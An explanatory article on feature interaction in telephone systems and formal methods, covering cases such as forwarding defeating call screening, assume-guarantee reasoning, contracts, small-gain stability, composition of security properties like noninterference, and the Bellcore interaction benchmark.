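# Feature Interaction: How Individually Correct Components Fail Together

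## What a feature interaction is

A feature interaction occurs when one part of a system behaves differently because another part is present. The name comes from telephone engineering, where a feature is an extra, such as call forwarding, that a company adds to the basic service of connecting two people. Engineers tend to build and test features one at a time, and each works as intended. Problems arise when a customer switches on two at once, or when customers with different features call each other. Telephone companies met the problem early, but Dagstuhl's *Feature Interactions* (2014), a seminar report from a German computer science centre, also lists internet applications, cars and computational biology among the fields where researchers have encountered it.

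### Two telephone cases

Call waiting and call forwarding on busy are both for people who don't want to miss a call while they are talking. The Bell Labs article *1A Voice Storage System* (1982) describes call waiting as a service that notifies the customer of a second call, which the customer can answer by putting the first caller on hold. With call forwarding on busy, the network sends incoming calls to a number the customer chose in advance when the line is busy.

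Suppose a customer who subscribes to both call waiting and forwarding on busy is talking to a friend when a second caller dials in. Call waiting requires the switch (the machine that connects calls) to signal the new call and let the customer take it. Forwarding on busy requires the switch to send the same call somewhere else. If the switch forwards the call, call waiting fails because the customer never gets the chance to answer, and if it signals the call to the customer instead, forwarding fails. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) introduce the problem with this case in *Feature interaction*, a review of the telephone research, and note that the customer's expectations go unmet either way.

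Their other case involves several people. Customer A subscribes to originating call screening, which blocks outgoing calls to a list of numbers, and has put C's number on the list. Customer B forwards calls to C when B's line is busy.

1. A dials B. B is not on A's list, so the screening feature lets the call through.
2. B is already talking to someone, so B's forwarding feature redirects the call to C.
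3. C answers, and A's telephone now has a connection to the one line that A had barred.

If the network instead stops the call at step 2, A's screening works, but the call never reaches C, where B signed up to have busy calls sent. Nobody here subscribes to both features. Calder and colleagues consider such cases very difficult to detect, because the features may become active at different stages of a call and in different places in the network.

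Pamela Zave (1995), in *Secrets of call forwarding*, tells the screening case as a family story. A parent bars calls to a certain number, a friend of the child forwards the friend's own telephone to that number, and the child calls the friend. Should the call go through? Zave thinks not, because a parent who sets up screening distrusts whoever is at the other end, however the call gets there. But if the parent only wanted to avoid the high charges of premium-rate numbers, there is a case for letting the call through, since the friend's parents would pay for the forwarded part. (Zave doubts that responsible parents would want this.)

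### The formal definition

A *feature* is an increment of functionality, and the *base system* is the core service that features extend or modify. In telephony, the base system is plain old telephone service, which lets people lift the handset, dial, talk, and hang up. A *property* is a precise statement that a component or system must satisfy. For a feature that displays the caller's number, one property might be that the subscriber's telephone shows a number exactly when it starts ringing, and that the number is the caller's.

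The *composition operator*, written ⊕, is the rule for combining the base system and the features into one system. It determines what happens when two features react to the same event, so the choice of operator matters. du Bousquet (1999), in *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking Experience Report*, built models of telephone features and combined them under two operators. One gave a chosen feature priority whenever two were active. The other merged their outputs and marked the result as undefined if the two features sent different messages. When a customer had both number display and call forwarding, the merging operator sent an incoming call to the forwarding number but still displayed the caller's number on the first telephone, which never rang. The priority operator, with forwarding on top, removed that fault because forwarding's blank output to the display overrode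 the number.

Engineers have several ways of checking whether a system satisfies a property:

- A *proof* derives the property by logical steps from a description of the system, and so covers every case the description allows.
- *Model checking* is an exhaustive search by computer through all the states that a model of the system can reach. If the property fails somewhere, the checker can produce the sequence of events that leads there.
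- *Testing* runs the system, or a model of it, on a selection of inputs and watches for violations.

Exhaustive search can take too much memory and time. In du Bousquet's experiment, the simplest pairs of features had more than 2,000 states and 17,000 transitions, and the model checker ran out of memory or time on four of the twelve pairs. Testing scales better, but finding no interaction is weaker evidence that none exists. Du Bousquet tried around a million test cases on each configuration and still could not establish that an interaction was absent.

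With these terms, du Bousquet gives the definition that much of the formal research shares. Let N be the base system (the network), F₁ to Fₙ the features, and P₁ to Pₙ the properties that the features must satisfy. Read ⊨ as "satisfies", ⊭ as "does not satisfy" and ∧ as "and". There is an interaction when both of these hold:

N ⊕ Fᵢ ⊨ Pᵢ, for every i from 1 to n

N ⊕ F₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Fₙ ⊭ P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ

In words, each feature's property holds when that feature is the only one added to the network, but at least one property fails when all the features are added. In the screening case, F₁ is A's screening, and P₁ is the property that no call from A ever reaches C. F₂ is B's forwarding, and P₂ is the property that every call to B while B's line is busy goes on to C. If only screening is added to the plain telephone service, P₁ holds, because without forwarding a call can only end at the number the caller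 dialled. If only forwarding is added, P₂ holds. If both are added and A calls B while B is busy, the call must reach C to satisfy P₂ but must not reach C to satisfy P₁, so the two properties cannot both hold.

The screening feature has no bug in the usual sense. It was correct given a fact about the network, namely that calls end where the caller aimed them, and forwarding made that fact false. (Logicians call an addition of this kind non-monotonic.)

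In *Detecting Feature Interactions in the Terrestrial Trunked Radio (TETRA) Network*, Adekunle and Schneider turned the definition into a procedure for checking a digital radio system meant for organisations such as the police. They check the base system against its own requirements, then the base with each feature separately, and finally the base with several features at once. Since every feature has already passed on its own, a requirement that fails in the last step points to the combination.

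The definition depends on the choice of ⊕, so features that interact under one rule of combination may not interact under another. *Developing Approaches for Solving a Telecommunications Feature Subscription Problem* (2014) gives the example of a do-not-disturb feature that blocks incoming calls and a call-logging feature that records them. If do-not-disturb comes first, blocked calls never reach the log, but if call logging comes first, both features work. *Feature Specification and Refinement with State Transition Diagrams* (2014) defines a stronger notion, under which two features conflict if an engineer can add either one to a system but no system exists that includes both. The screening case looks like a conflict of this kind, at least as long as P₁ and P₂ keep their present wording, because no reordering can both send a call to C and keep it from C.

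The result of the formal test depends on how people choose to word the properties. Thomas (1997), in *Modelling and Analysing User Views of Telecommunications Services*, distinguishes two features that customers could easily confuse. Dial barring stops the subscriber from dialling a listed number directly, while call barring stops any connection to that number, including through somebody else's forwarding. The call that ends up at C violates call barring but not dial barring, so the test finds a violation only if A has call barring. The test can detect violations only of properties that someone has written down.

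### Interactions that people want

Features exist to change what a system does, and some of them are supposed to change what other features do, so a feature interaction is not necessarily a fault. In *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, Zave (1999) objects that most of the literature assumes all interactions are bad.

Zave's main example concerns "busy treatments", the things a telephone system can do when the line is busy: forward the call, interrupt the conversation, try again later, or offer voice mail. Suppose the designer gives each treatment an action, a condition that enables it, and a priority, and the composition operator carries out only the enabled treatment with the highest priority. A customer has voice mail at low priority and forwarding at high priority, and the conditions for both are met. The system forwards the call and voice mail does nothing, although it should answer according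 to its own description.

This is an interaction by the formal definition, since voice mail's property held when voice mail was alone and fails now. It is also what the designer intended. The priorities let an engineer add a new treatment without changing the old ones. Without priorities, someone would have to rewrite voice mail's condition from E₁ to "E₁ and not E₂", where E₂ is the condition for forwarding, and revise it again for each later treatment that should take precedence.

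In other good interactions, one feature helps another work. For example, when a physician calls a patient from home, an identification feature shows the physician's professional number instead of the home number. If the patient calls back after the physician has gone out, the call goes to the professional number, so a second feature can locate the physician and put the call through.

Thomas also points out that failing the formal test does not necessarily mean anything undesirable has happened. Call waiting, for instance, cannot work without changing what it means for a line to be busy. It therefore helps to separate the general idea of an interaction from the test. Au and Atlee (1997), in *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*, count any case where adding a feature affects the behaviour of existing services as an interaction. The formal definition covers only the cases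 where the effect breaks a stated property, and somebody still has to judge whether the break matters.

Sometimes that judgement depends on facts that the telephone network does not have. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, Bob forwards his to Carol, and somebody calls Alice. Whether Carol's telephone should ring depends on why Alice and Bob forwarded their calls, which the settings don't record. If Alice is on vacation and Bob is her secretary, Carol's telephone should ring, because Bob is taking Alice's calls and can be reached at Carol's telephone today. If instead Bob is on vacation, Carol is his secretary, and Alice has borrowed his office, Carol's telephone should not ring, because Alice is sitting beside Bob's telephone and can answer it herself.

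In the 1995 paper, Zave argues that such questions have no right answer as people usually pose them, because "call forwarding" refers to two different situations. In "follow me" forwarding, the subscriber expects to be somewhere else and wants calls to ring there, so the new number stands for a telephone. In "delegate" forwarding, the subscriber wants another person to take the calls, so the number stands for a person, and that person's own forwarding should apply. Offering these as separate features resolves the puzzle about Carol. I find this argument more convincing for forwarding than for screening, where Zave has to guess what parents want.

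### How the problem arose

Features of this kind became practical when computers took over call switching. McSorley and Freeman of AT&T date the company's first electronic central office switch, the No. 1 ESS in Succasunna, New Jersey, to 30 May 1965. This switch and its successors brought three-way calling, speed dialling and call forwarding to ordinary customers. By 1974 AT&T had 475 electronic central offices serving almost six million lines.

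Sources differ on when engineers recognised the problem. *About Feature Interaction*, a page on Zave's website, gives the early 1980s, while *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems* (Reiff-Marganiec, 2002) gives the late 1980s. The two dates may mark different stages. Reiff-Marganiec explains that experienced designers used to resolve interactions by hand, which worked while there were few features and most came from the company that had built the base product.

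Neither condition lasted. *The feature interaction problem in telecommunications systems* (Bowen, Dworack and colleagues, 1989), presented at a conference in Bournemouth in July 1989, described feature interaction as a key obstacle to several vendors developing features at the same time. Regular international workshops followed from 1992. The number of combinations was also growing much faster than the number of features. Ten features make 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more, and thirty features make over a billion groups.

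### Detection, resolution and prevention

Cameron and Velthuijsen (1993), in *Feature interactions in telecommunications systems*, sorted the existing remedies into detection, resolution and prevention (or avoidance), and judged that each solved only part of the problem. *Detection* means finding interactions. In the screening case, a model checker might report the sequence in which A dials B, B is busy and the call reaches C. *Resolution* means deciding which behaviour takes precedence, for example with a rule that screening overrides forwarding. *Prevention* means designing the system so that the unwanted interaction cannot arise, perhaps by checking every forwarded call against the original caller's screening list.

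The call waiting case has a familiar resolution. Thomas makes the precedence of the two features depend on the state of the call. The first call to arrive during a conversation triggers call waiting, and a further call goes to the forwarding number. Alianza's *Feature cheat sheet*, part of the documentation for a current telephone product, gives a similar order, in which forwarding on busy runs after call waiting. This does not strictly satisfy both of the original requirements, because it changes what "busy" means for the forwarding feature, but most customers would probably accept the change.

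Resolution is harder when a conflict is first detected during a live call, since the network has to resolve it immediately and may have little information about the features involved. Many of the run-time systems reviewed by Calder and colleagues ended the call. The reviewers were not sure this was a bad choice, because a single call costs little and losing one might at most annoy the people on the line, while a cleverer resolution could take longer to compute and still confuse them.

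## When proofs about parts hold for the whole

For some ways of combining parts, a proof about one part stays true when engineers add another. If this held for every way of combining them, feature interaction would be a small problem.

### When combining parts only removes histories

A *trace* is the sequence of events in one possible run of a system. A system S can be described by the set of all its traces, and a property P is the set of all traces that meet a requirement. S satisfies P when every trace of S is in P, or S ⊆ P. Any system whose traces are a subset of S therefore satisfies P too.

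Running components in parallel has this effect. Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, gives a standard definition. Each component has its own list of events, and an event on both lists can happen only when both components take part in it. If E₁ and E₂ are the lists and T₁ and T₂ the sets of traces, the combined system has the traces

T = { t : t restricted to E₁ is in T₁, and t restricted to E₂ is in T₂ }

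where "restricted to E₁" means deleting every event that is not on the first list.

A lift's door controller handles the events *open*, *close* and *move*, and never allows *move* between *open* and *close*. An engineer adds a dispatcher, which shares the event *move* and permits it only after somebody presses a button (*call*). The combined lift has the trace *open, close, call, move*, but not *open, call, move*, because deleting *call* leaves *open, move*, which is not a trace of the door controller. A badly written dispatcher might stop the lift from moving, but it cannot make the lift move with the door open, so the engineer does not have to repeat the proof about the door controller.

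Proofs about parts can hold for the whole when they concern *safety properties*, which rule out some bad event, so that any violation happens at a definite moment. *Liveness properties* require that something good eventually happens, and they can fail in the combined system even when each component satisfies them alone. Suppose one component does *a* and then *b*, another does *b* and then *a*, and they must perform each event together. Each finishes its work when alone, but together they never start, because neither is ready for the event that the other needs first. The combined system still satisfies every safety property of its parts, but only because it does nothing. Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, find specifications made only of safety properties unsatisfying for this reason.

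### Why adding a feature is different

Telephone features both remove and add traces. Bredereke (2004), in *On Feature Orientation and on Requirements Encapsulation Using Families of Requirements*, points out that call forwarding prevents calls to the original destination and makes new ones to somewhere else. When A dials a busy B on the plain service, the trace is *A dials B, A hears the busy tone*. With forwarding on busy, it is *A dials B, C's telephone rings*. The plain service had no such trace, so the subset argument does not cover it. A's screening relied on calls ending where the caller aimed them, which is true in every trace of the plain service but not in this one.

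The telephone industry designed the Intelligent Network, its standard framework for adding features, to let a feature interrupt basic call processing at a defined point, run its own instructions, and return control at more or less any other point. Bredereke observes that a feature can therefore change basic call processing arbitrarily.

Adding a feature to a system takes away conclusions that held before, which makes it a *non-monotonic extension*. Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that a new premise never takes a conclusion away. Calder and colleagues credit Velthuijsen (1995) with first stating this difficulty and with suggesting non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel old conclusions. Most researchers kept to ordinary logic and looked for ways around the problem. Hall, for example, separated each feature's foreground behaviour from its background behaviour. Many apparent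 interactions were clashes between one feature's foreground and another's background, which Hall could set aside as spurious.

*Feature Interaction as a Satisfiability Problem* (Areces, Bouma and de Rijke, 1999) describes how adding a feature to a telephone service can contradict the service's existing rules. The rules for the plain service determine what each action does to each telephone. One of them says that if a caller has a dial tone and the other telephone is idle, dialling makes the other telephone ring. The feature to be added was terminating call screening, which lets a customer refuse calls from listed numbers. The obvious way to add it is with a rule that a call from a listed number never makes the customer's telephone ring. But when a listed caller has a dial tone and dials the customer's idle telephone, the old rule requires it to ring and the new one forbids it.

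Areces and colleagues conclude that adding a feature always contradicts the base system if the model of the base system is complete. They remove the contradiction by replacing the old rule with two new ones: callers not on the list get through, and callers on it hear a busy tone. Every earlier result that used the old rule then needs a new proof. An engineer could also avoid the contradiction by describing the base system more vaguely, but could then prove less about it.

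### Assumptions and guarantees

If a proof depends on facts about a component's surroundings, the engineer can include those facts as a condition in the result. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, the result has the form "this component guarantees M, provided that its environment satisfies E". The environment includes the users, the network and all the other components. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a digital circuit that expects a 0 or a 1 on its input wire and may behave bizarrely if the voltage is halfway between. A sensible specification guarantees nothing in that case, so E excludes such voltages.

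The engineer then has to show that the assumptions hold once the components are connected. For two components, and an assumption E about the world outside both of them, the rule that Abadi and Lamport study goes like this:

1. Component 1 guarantees M₁ if its environment satisfies E₁, and component 2 guarantees M₂ if its environment satisfies E₂.
2. E and M₂ together imply E₁, and E and M₁ together imply E₂.
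3. Therefore the combined system guarantees M₁ and M₂ whenever E holds.

If only component 2 relies on its partner, there is no difficulty, because M₁ follows from E, E₂ follows from M₁, and M₂ follows from E₂. But if each component relies on the other, the argument is circular. In the simplest case, each component assumes exactly what the other guarantees, and the engineer has proved "if M₂ then M₁" and "if M₁ then M₂". Both statements are true when M₁ and M₂ are both false, so by plain logic they prove neither M₁ nor M₂. Abadi and Plotkin, in *A Logical View of Composition* (1993), call the reasoning "obviously (and intriguingly) circular".

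It is still valid for some properties. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows the difference with two small programs. One repeatedly sets the variable c to the current value of d, and the other repeatedly sets d to the current value of c. Both variables start at 0.

Suppose the guarantees are "c is always 0" and "d is always 0". Each program meets its guarantee if the other does, and when they run together both variables stay at 0. Now suppose the guarantees are "c eventually equals 1" and "d eventually equals 1". Each program copies the other's value, so it again meets its guarantee if the other does. But when they run together, both variables stay at 0 forever, so both guarantees fail.

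For "always 0" to fail, one variable has to change first. The program that changed it would have broken its guarantee while the other was still keeping its own, which its specification forbids. "Eventually 1" can fail without either program being the first to break its guarantee. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission".

This argument depends on exactly what "guarantees M if E" means. In the 1993 paper it meant ordinary implication over a whole history. As Abadi and Lamport later explained, this allows a component to break its guarantee first, as long as the environment breaks its assumption at some later time. No real component could exploit this, since it would have to predict what its environment would do. The stronger 1995 version requires the component to satisfy M through step n + 1 if the environment satisfies E through step n. The circular argument then becomes an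 induction. Both guarantees hold at the start. If both hold through step n, then so do both assumptions, and therefore both guarantees hold through step n + 1.

The main condition in the 1993 theorem is that the assumptions about the environment are safety properties. The guarantees can include liveness. For example, a component may guarantee that it will eventually answer every request, provided that its environment obeys the signalling protocol. The theorem does not support two components that each guarantee to act eventually if the other does. The person writing the proof has to remove this circularity by hand, and Abadi and Lamport mention a method by Stark that requires extra assertions to do so.

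The 1995 paper also has a more useful example of a sound circle. Two processes compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b. One subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and the other subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. In a realistic implementation, the first process copies b into a private variable, then compares, then subtracts. If b changed after the copying, the process could subtract an outdated value. Its proof therefore has to assume that b does not change while a is larger. The other process changes b only when b is larger, so the assumption holds, and the same argument works in the other direction. Each proof needs only one fact about the other process, not its full program, and this accounts for most of the saving in larger systems.

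By 1995 Abadi and Lamport had tried their composition theorem only on toy examples, although a companion theorem, for splitting a self-contained system into parts that engineers can refine separately, was in use on a multiplier circuit. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) show that several of the rules for combining proofs are incomplete, meaning that some true properties of a combined system can't be proved using only those rules. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) gives a complete circular rule and an efficient way to turn its circular proofs into non-circular ones, so the circularity seems to be mostly a convenience for whoever writes the proof.

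### Contracts

A *contract* is a pair (A, G), where A is what a component assumes about its environment and G is what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. Albert Benveniste and colleagues developed contracts into a general theory, partly for industries such as carmaking, where different companies build the parts.

Suppose a distance sensor assumes a supply of at least 4.5 volts and guarantees a reading every 10 milliseconds. A brake controller assumes a reading at least every 20 milliseconds and guarantees to brake within 50 milliseconds of detecting an obstacle. The contract for the pair assumes only the 4.5-volt supply, because the sensor's guarantee satisfies the controller's assumption. If the supplier later offers a sensor that works at 4 volts and reports every 5 milliseconds, the new sensor's contract *refines* the old one, meaning that it assumes no more and guarantees no less.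 The carmaker can therefore install the new sensor without redoing the proof about the brakes.

In terms of traces, A and G are sets, and a component satisfies the contract if all its traces that lie in A also lie in G. By convention, G also includes every trace outside A, since the component has promised nothing there. The contract for two components together is then

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ (everything outside G₁ ∩ G₂)

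The second line gives the weakest sufficient assumption about the environment. If both components keep their guarantees, the environment only has to meet the parts of their assumptions that those guarantees don't cover.

This algebra does not solve the problem of circular reasoning. For the two copying programs and their "eventually 1" guarantees, the formula for G gives "both variables eventually equal 1, or neither does", which is true but not very useful. For "always 0", it gives the same "both or neither" result, even though both variables do always equal 0. The engineer still needs the step-by-step induction to prove that stronger conclusion.

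Contracts also clarify what goes wrong with call forwarding. A network with forwarding does not refine the plain network, because it no longer guarantees that a call reaches the number the caller dialed. If the screening feature's contract lists that guarantee as an assumption, the check fails when somebody adds forwarding, and the failure identifies the assumption responsible. If the contract omits the assumption, the check passes.

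### A numerical example

Circular dependence also occurs between continuous quantities, such as the temperatures of two rooms or the speeds of two motors. Consider two parts whose states are x₁ and x₂, where a prime marks a rate of change:

x₁′ = −x₁ + 1.2 x₂

x₂′ = −x₂ + 1.2 x₁

Each part takes the other's state as its input. With no input, each state decays to zero. If x₂ stays between −u and u, then x₁ eventually settles between about −1.2u and 1.2u, wherever it started. An engineer who tests each part separately will find that bounded inputs always produce bounded outputs and call both parts stable.

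Adding the equations shows what happens when the parts are connected. The sum s = x₁ + x₂ obeys s′ = 0.2s, so it grows exponentially unless it starts at zero. If both states start at 1, each is about 7.4 after 10 units of time and about 22,000 after 50. The number 0.2 is an *eigenvalue* of the pair, the growth rate of a pattern that keeps its shape while it grows or shrinks. The other eigenvalue, −2.2, is the growth rate of the difference between the states, which shrinks toward zero. With 0.8 in place of 1.2, the sum obeys s′ = −0.2s and the pair is stable. Both states then fall from 1 to about 0.14 after 10 units of time.

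The circular rule does not cover boundedness, because boundedness is not a safety property. If x₁ is bounded whenever x₂ is, and x₂ is bounded whenever x₁ is, it does not follow that both are bounded. A quantity is bounded if it stays below some limit, but the limit can be any number, so there is no moment at which a growing quantity violates the property.

The engineer can turn it into one by naming a limit, say 10. Suppose both states start between −10 and 10, the coefficient is 0.8, and x₁ is the first to reach 10. At that moment x₂ is at most 10, so the rate of change of x₁ is at most −10 + 8 = −2, and x₁ falls. The same reasoning applies to x₂ and to the lower limit, so neither state can leave the range. With a coefficient of 1.2, the rate could be −10 + 12 = 2, and x₁ could keep rising. A part with that coefficient is guaranteed to stay within 12 if its input stays within 10, but the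 other part's guarantee requires it to stay within 10.

Control engineers have a general test of this kind. The *gain* of a part is the largest factor by which it can multiply the size of its input, here 1.2 or 0.8. The *small-gain condition* requires the product of the gains around the loop to be below 1. The product is 1.44 for the unstable pair and 0.64 for the stable pair. One part may amplify its input if the other part's gain is low enough. For example, coefficients of 2 and 0.4 have a product of 0.8, so that pair is stable too.

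The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the second equation becomes x₂′ = −x₂ − 1.2 x₁, the product of the gains is still 1.44, but the eigenvalues are −1 ± 1.2i and both states spiral in to zero. Gains measure size but not sign, so the test rejects some pairs that are stable together. For many purposes this is acceptable, because the person combining the parts needs only one number for each. But they can't work out that number from a data sheet that describes a part only as "stable", so it has to be supplied.

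### Properties of many histories at once

The subset argument about the lift applies only to properties that can be judged one trace at a time. The average response time over all possible runs can't be judged this way, because no single run determines it. Neither can secrecy, and the argument fails badly there.

Suppose a computer has "high" users, who handle secrets, and "low" users, who must learn nothing about what the high users do. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions*, considers the requirement that every legal low-level history can occur with every legal high-level history. A low user who sees some output then cannot rule out anything the high users might have done. No single trace can show whether a system meets this requirement, because that depends on what else could have happened.

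A system that can produce any trace trivially meets the requirement. Keeping only the traces in which each high input appears as a low output one step later leaves a subset of the original that reveals every secret. Removing traces never made the door controller violate its requirement, but here it makes the system violate this one. McLean concludes that Abadi and Lamport's composition principle does not apply to requirements of this kind.

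Daryl McCullough had already found in 1987 that secure components can form an insecure system. According to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), McCullough showed that several standard definitions of security can hold for each component but not for the whole system. One is *noninterference*, which requires that high-level activity not affect what low-level users see. A well-known example, usually credited to McCullough, goes roughly as follows.

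Machine A receives secret messages and sends out others at random times and in random numbers. At some point it stops counting and reports to the low users whether the total number sent and received is odd or even. They learn nothing from this about the messages A received, because A might always have sent one more or one fewer. Machine B works the same way, and both machines are secure.

When the two machines are connected, everything A sends goes to B, everything B sends goes to A, and A signals B when to stop counting. A also receives secret messages from outside. Each message between the machines adds one to both totals, so the random messages that hid each machine's input cancel out when the totals are compared. Each message from outside adds one to A's total only. If A announces "odd" and B announces "even", the low users therefore know that an odd number of secret messages came in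 from outside.

The leak occurs only when messages go in both directions. If B sent its messages to another high user instead of back to A, those messages would still hide B's total. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes when there is no feedback. They also gave a way to connect systems with feedback that preserves noninterference.

McLean worked out which of several definitions still hold when parts are connected in different ways. Each definition requires that if certain traces are possible, some mixture of them is possible too. The table shows whether the combined system satisfies a definition when both parts do. In a cascade, one part's output feeds the other, and the second part sends nothing back.

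| Definition | What must also be possible | Cascade | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | The high events of any trace with the low events of any other | Survives | Survives |
| Noninference | Any trace with all its high events blanked out | Survives | Survives |
| Generalized noninterference | The high inputs of any trace with the low events of any other, where high outputs may differ | Survives | Depends on the systems |
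| Generalized noninference | Any trace with its high inputs blanked out, where high outputs may differ | Survives | Depends on the systems |

The two definitions that survive feedback have drawbacks. Separability does not allow low-level events to affect high-level ones, which rules out ordinary designs such as a secret log of what low users do. Noninference is too strict for systems that produce secret output without secret input. It is also too lax in general, since it allows added high-level input to influence what low users see. McCullough's own replacement, in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990), was restrictiveness. Connecting restrictive systems always gives another restrictive system, though McLean considers separability simpler.

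Forward correctability also survives composition, and Mantel later found a weaker property that does too, although an earlier publication had stated that no such property existed. Mantel also showed that some security properties can emerge when parts are combined under the right conditions, even if nobody has proved them of the parts. But Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* shows that two systems can both satisfy the security condition that practical tools such as Jif, JSFlow and the SPARK Examiner enforce, and still form an insecure system when they run in parallel.

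### What the theorems require

These theorems apply only if the assumptions are complete. Calder and colleagues quote Hoover and Rochefort, who regarded initial "accidental" correctness as a major cause of feature interactions. A feature works because of some unrecorded fact about the network, and it keeps working until another feature changes that fact. A recorded assumption can also be false. In Abadi and Lamport's example, a keyboard program may assume that nobody presses two keys at once, but it cannot control the user's fingers. Somebody has to check each assumption against the environment where the component will run.

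The composition operator also has to match how the real parts behave when connected. Abadi and Lamport found this with two queues, each able to hold N items, where the first passes its items to the second. Together they should behave like one queue that holds 2N + 1 items, including one in transit between them. But in their style of specification, the obvious statement of this was false. The first queue's specification did not cover the pair's output end, and the second's did not cover the pair's input end, so the combination allowed one item to enter and another to leave at the same instant. The specification of the large queue allowed only one such change at a time.

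They repaired the proof by adding the condition that different components never change their outputs at the same time. The repaired proof is correct, but it covers only equipment that meets this condition, or for which treating simultaneous changes as successive ones makes no difference. Someone has to examine the equipment to establish that one of these holds.

Descriptions of single events can hide the same kind of mismatch. If a specification treats typing a character as one indivisible action, it has no trace in which a second key goes down before the first comes up. Fast typists often overlap keys this way, and a proof based on that specification does not cover those keystrokes.

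## Catalogues of telephone interactions and their causes

Collections of cases where combined features went wrong can show which assumptions people forget to write down. The collection that later researchers cite most often comes from Bellcore, the research company of the regional American telephone companies. In *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond* (IN is the Intelligent Network), Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues (1993) wanted to show how wide the problem was and to let people check how much of it a proposed remedy would cover. They call their examples "prototypical", so they presumably chose cases to illustrate kinds of trouble rather than sampling customers' complaints.

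### The Bellcore benchmark

The 1994 version has 22 numbered examples, one of which contains two interactions. Its first classification counts the users and the network components involved, and a separate class covers clashes between a customer's feature and something the telephone company runs for itself, such as billing. Au and Atlee go through the whole list in order, which gives these totals:

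| Class | Examples | A typical case |
|---|---|---|
| One user, one component | 5 | Call waiting and three-way calling need the same piece of equipment |
| One user, several components | 3 | Credit-card calling and voice mail both use the "#" key |
| Several users, one component | 2 | Forwarding defeats screening |
| Several users, several components | 8 | Two callback features keep finding each other's line busy |
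| Customer feature and system feature | 4 | Long-distance calling upsets a charge for each call |

Forwarding also defeats screening in one of the eight examples with several components. An engineer repairing both cases would probably see them as the same problem, but this classification separates them.

The second classification is by cause, since Cameron and colleagues reason that problems with the same cause may have the same solution. The three main causes are violated assumptions, limits on what the network supports, and problems intrinsic to distributed systems. Bredereke lists the twelve subclasses of these causes in *Feature Orientation Considered Harmful?*. The labels are terse, and some interactions fit more than one.

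### Violated assumptions

The assumptions concern naming, the availability of data, administrative domains, call control and signalling.

A feature relies on an assumption about *naming* when it treats a number as identifying a person. Zave describes a forwarding feature that replaces the caller's number with the forwarder's, on the grounds that the forwarder is responsible for that part of the call. Alice calls Bob, who forwards his calls to Carol. Carol has blocked calls from Alice, but her telephone rings anyway because the call appears to come from Bob. If Carol misses the call and uses call return, it dials Bob's number, and Bob's forwarding sends the call back to Carol. Blocking and call return both work correctly only if the number attached to a call belongs to the person who made it.

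The same thing can happen by email. Bob writes to Alice from an anonymous address, and a remailer forwards her replies to his real one. If she writes while he is on holiday, his automatic reply goes to her from the real address and reveals who he is.

A feature that displays the caller's number assumes that this data is available. The assumption fails when the caller has blocked delivery of the number. Bredereke mentions one compromise, in which the display shows 1-111-1111-1111 for every unlisted caller.

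Assumptions about *administrative domains* are about who runs each part of a call. One of the benchmark's examples combines long-distance calling with a charge for each call. A long-distance call consists of several segments, so a local company that charges when its segment connects could bill the caller for a call that nobody answered.

*Call control* means deciding what happens to a call in progress. Three-way calling works only if the subscriber can put the other party on hold, but callers cannot put 911, the emergency service, on hold. Shehata, Eberlein and Fapojuwo (2007), in *A taxonomy for identifying requirement interactions in software systems*, give the example of an elderly person who falls ill at home. If the patient calls a son first and then 911, three-way calling puts the son on hold and both calls work. If the patient calls 911 first, the patient cannot add the son.

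The *signalling* example involves automatic callback, which a caller activates after hearing a busy signal. The feature monitors the other line and sets up the call when that line becomes free. Suppose B has call waiting and is talking to C when A calls. Call waiting stops the network from sending A a busy signal, since B might take the second call, so A cannot activate automatic callback even if B ignores the call.

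### Limits of the network

Some of the benchmark's interactions occur because a telephone can send very few signals, so designers give the same signal several meanings. Bredereke counts twelve buttons and a hook switch.

The "#" key is the standard example. Some calling cards let a traveller press "#" at the end of a call to make another one without entering the card number and PIN again. Many voice mail systems also use "#", for instance to mark the end of a password. The trouble starts when the traveller uses the card to pick up messages:

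1. The traveller enters the card number and PIN, then dials the voice mail service.
2. Voice mail answers and waits for a password followed by "#".
3. The traveller enters the password and presses "#". The card feature takes this as a request for a new call and disconnects voice mail.

If the card feature ignored the key instead, voice mail would work but the traveller would lose the shortcut. Bell solved this by making card users hold "#" down for at least two seconds, which in effect adds a new signal. Bredereke (2002), in *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements*, points out that existing telephones cannot provide enough such signals for all the features that need them.

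The "flash", a brief press of the hook switch, is even more overloaded. Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, finds four meanings for it in two features, call waiting and three-way calling. Customers can use it to get a dial tone, add a party to the call, switch between two calls, or drop the last person added. The network usually avoids the ambiguity by switching one feature off while the other is in use, and customers have to learn when this happens.

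The signals that a telephone gives its owner are ambiguous too. In Griffeth's household, somebody would finish listening to voice mail and press the hook too briefly before making the next call. The switch read this as a flash and put voice mail on hold. When the next call ended, the telephone rang, and whoever picked it up heard the voice mail menu. (Internet telephony removes much of this difficulty, since, as Lennox and Schulzrinne, in *Feature Interaction in Internet Telephony*, explain, a device can state explicitly what it wants.)

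The other limit is on communication between network components. Area number calling lets a chain such as Domino's Pizza advertise one number everywhere. The switch sends the dialled number and the caller's area to a database, which returns the number of the local branch. Call screening also queries a database, to get the list of barred numbers. Some switches allow only one query per call, to protect against endless loops. If the caller has screening, it uses up that query before the switch can look up the branch, so the caller can't reach Domino's. Allowing two queries would fix this pair, but the problem would return if a customer subscribed to a third feature that needs a query.

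### Problems of distributed systems

The last group of causes would remain even if telephones had many more keys. Bredereke lists five: competition for equipment, features that customers set up for themselves, features that only some parts of the network support, unlucky timing, and operations that other events can interrupt.

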